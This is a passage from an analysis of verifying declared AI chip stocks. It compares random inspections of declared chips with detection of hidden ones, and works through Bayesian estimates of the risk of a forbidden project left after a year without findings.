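Suppose a country declares one million chips, and sales records suggest that up to 50,000 more may be undeclared. With about 3,000 random checks, the inspector has a 95% chance of noticing if 1,000 declared chips are missing. The country could then have as many as 51,000 chips outside the inspector's control. For the same 95% chance of noticing a loss of 100, the inspector needs about 29,500 checks, which lowers the 51,000 only to 50,100. At Shavit's rate, the extra checks would take more than 26 inspectors a year and reduce the uncertainty by less than 2%. The same people could probably achieve more by tracing old sales.

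The same limit applies to the inspector's confidence that nobody is breaking the rules. Suppose that before a year's inspections, the inspector sees a 10% chance of a forbidden project on declared chips, a 10% chance of one on hidden chips, and an 80% chance of neither. Let p be the probability of detecting a project on declared chips, and h the probability of detecting one on hidden chips. If the inspector finds nothing all year, the chance that a project exists is

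[0.1(1 − p) + 0.1(1 − h)] / [0.1(1 − p) + 0.1(1 − h) + 0.8]

These starting figures are invented. For different values of p and h, the results are:

| Detection on declared chips (p) | Remaining risk if h = 20% | Remaining risk if h = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.0% | 10.1% |
| 90% | 10.1% | 5.9% |
| 99% | 9.2% | 4.9% |
| 100% | 9.1% | 4.8% |

If the inspector detects only 20% of hidden projects, even perfect inspection of declared sites leaves a risk of 9.1%. Improving those inspections from 90% to 100% lowers the risk by one percentage point, while raising the detection rate for hidden projects from 20% to 60% lowers it by more than four points.

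The table also assumes that operators do not react to inspections. If better inspections of declared sites led every potential violator to use hidden chips instead, the chance of a hidden project would rise to 20%. With h still at 20%, the risk after a year without findings would be 16.7%, higher than the 14.0% in the first row. If the cost of hiding chips made half of those who would have used declared chips give up, the risk would be about 12.4%.
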